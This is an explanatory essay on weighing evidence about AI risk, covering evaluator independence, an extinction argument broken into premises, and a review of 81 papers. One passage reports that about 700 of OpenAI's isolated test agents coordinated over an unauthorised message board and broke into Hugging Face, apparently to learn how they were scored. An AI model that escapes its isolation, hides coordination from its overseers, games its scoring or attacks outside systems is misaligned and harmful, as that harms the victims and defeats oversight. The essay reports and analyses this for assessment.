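It is easiest to judge a claim apart from the person making it when outsiders can examine the evidence themselves, but in AI they often can't. AISI could test Mythos Preview before the public could because Anthropic gave it access. An evaluator who expects to ask for access to the next model has some reason to soften its criticism of this one, and an institute whose job is to study dangerous AI may also have a reason to conclude that a model is dangerous. AISI reduces these worries by publishing its failures and limits along with its successes, but readers still have to trust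 its account of how the tests went.

The people who checked the reported flaws also had interests. The six security firms worked with Anthropic. Maintainers who call a flaw minor save themselves work and embarrassment, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on vulnerabilities. Because these interests don't all favour the same answer, the groups' agreement is good evidence that many of the flaws are real. They disagree about how serious the flaws are.

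The attack by OpenAI's agents shows how much can depend on records that only a laboratory has. Hugging Face, one of the victims, announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, and four days later OpenAI found that agents it had been testing on hacking tasks were probably responsible. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports in August alongside OpenAI's. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

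Readers can believe the break-in happened without trusting OpenAI, because the victim reported it first. Outsiders will find it harder to confirm how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. Investigators have to work that out from records of what the agents did and wrote, and they depend on the company that ran the agents for records of their reasoning. An outside report is still much better than the company's account alone, particularly if the investigators choose which records to read.

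Anthropic promised in September that independent evaluators would work inside the company, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These evaluators could see things a visiting tester can't, including tests that a company runs but never publishes, which would help with the problem of selected evidence. But evaluators who work inside a laboratory every day may come to share its outlook, even if someone else pays them.

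How much such evaluators' reports are worth will depend on the terms:

- who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them
- whether they can see failed and abandoned tests
- whether the company can delay or edit what they publish
- whether the public will hear about it if the company sends them away

### Forecasts of extinction

AISI's tests can show what a model does on a simulated network this month. No test available now can show whether AI will one day kill everyone, and if the forecast came true nobody would be left to confirm it. A reader can still split the forecast into premises and consider the evidence for each. In their reply to the charge of fear-mongering, Yudkowsky and Soares list the claims that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends and ask readers to evaluate those. Spelled out a little further, the argument needs something like the following:

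1. Developers will build AI that is better than people at the things that bring power, such as planning, research, persuasion and hacking.
2. This AI will act on drives and goals of its own.
3. Its goals will be ones that nobody intended, because training gives developers too little control over them.
4. Those goals will give it a motive to kill people, or to take what they need to live.
5. It will have the means, and people won't stop it in time.

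A reader can estimate how likely each of the five premises is if the ones before it are true, then multiply the estimates. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance arrives at 59%, while someone who gives each 50% arrives at 3%, so two honest people can reach very different conclusions without any financial incentive. The result is only a rough guide, because splitting the same argument into ten steps can lead people to add doubt at each step and get a smaller number, and because AI might also cause a catastrophe in a way the premises don't cover.

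Some current evidence bears on the premises. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models beat that trend. This supports the premise about ability, but only in one field, and the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their developers had not wanted, which slightly supports the premise about unintended goals. But if METR is right that they were trying to understand the scoring, they may have been pursuing what their training rewarded, which developers might be able to correct. The premise that AI could overpower everyone has the least evidence, since defeating an undefended network does very little to show it.

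Future results could count for or against the forecast. The premise about unintended goals would look much weaker if researchers learned to predict from a model's training how it would behave in unfamiliar situations, and their predictions kept holding as models grew more capable. It would look stronger if more capable models increasingly behaved well only when they could detect that they were being observed. Outsiders could run such tests on any model they can use, and would have to rely on the laboratories' claims only for models the laboratories keep private.

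### A review of 81 papers

The technical case also has critics whose arguments don't depend on anyone's financial motives. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries, removed duplicates and papers that dealt with the subject only in passing, and were left with 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to examine its definition of AI, its way of estimating the chance and timing of a catastrophe, and its assumptions about the world in which the catastrophe would happen.

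Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by properties such as consciousness or sentience, and tended to assume that machines would acquire them. Many papers also gave probabilities or dates, which they think creates false precision. One paper, for example, put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5% and assumed that it would threaten humanity's existence as soon as anyone built it. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. An exception was a paper by Thorstad, who argued that any path to better AI will eventually be limited by resources and the laws of physics.

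Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritize. They offer a checklist of questions for reading such papers. One is whether the author moves from "AI" to "AGI" (AI with general, human-level abilities) without explaining how one becomes the other. Another is whether the author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI, but a reader could skip that question and still make nearly all of the same criticisms.

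Defenders of the forecast can reply that the review tested a weak version of it. The argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's premises doesn't require consciousness. A program that competently pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. AISI could likewise count the steps that Mythos Preview completed without asking what the model experienced. The review also left out books, blogs and other work outside the two databases, although Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that such publications dominate the debate. They ran their search in September 2024, so it missed the evidence from the models of 2025 and 2026. They mostly use words such as "many" to describe how common each fault is, so it is hard to tell how much of the literature would survive their criticism. But they published the list of papers, so anyone who doubts their reading can check it.

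A weak argument for a forecast, like a heavily discounted warning, only leaves a reader at her prior probability. To lower it, she would need evidence that one of the argument's premises is false. Thorstad's argument about physical limits is of that kind, though such limits might only delay dangerous AI, or AI might become dangerous before reaching them.

The reply doesn't successfully defend the papers that Bareis and colleagues criticise. A forecaster who says AI will probably disempower humanity by 2100 has to explain where the chips and electricity will come from, and why nobody will intervene. Until he does, his date rests mostly on his own judgement, and readers have to treat it as testimony even if he owns no shares.
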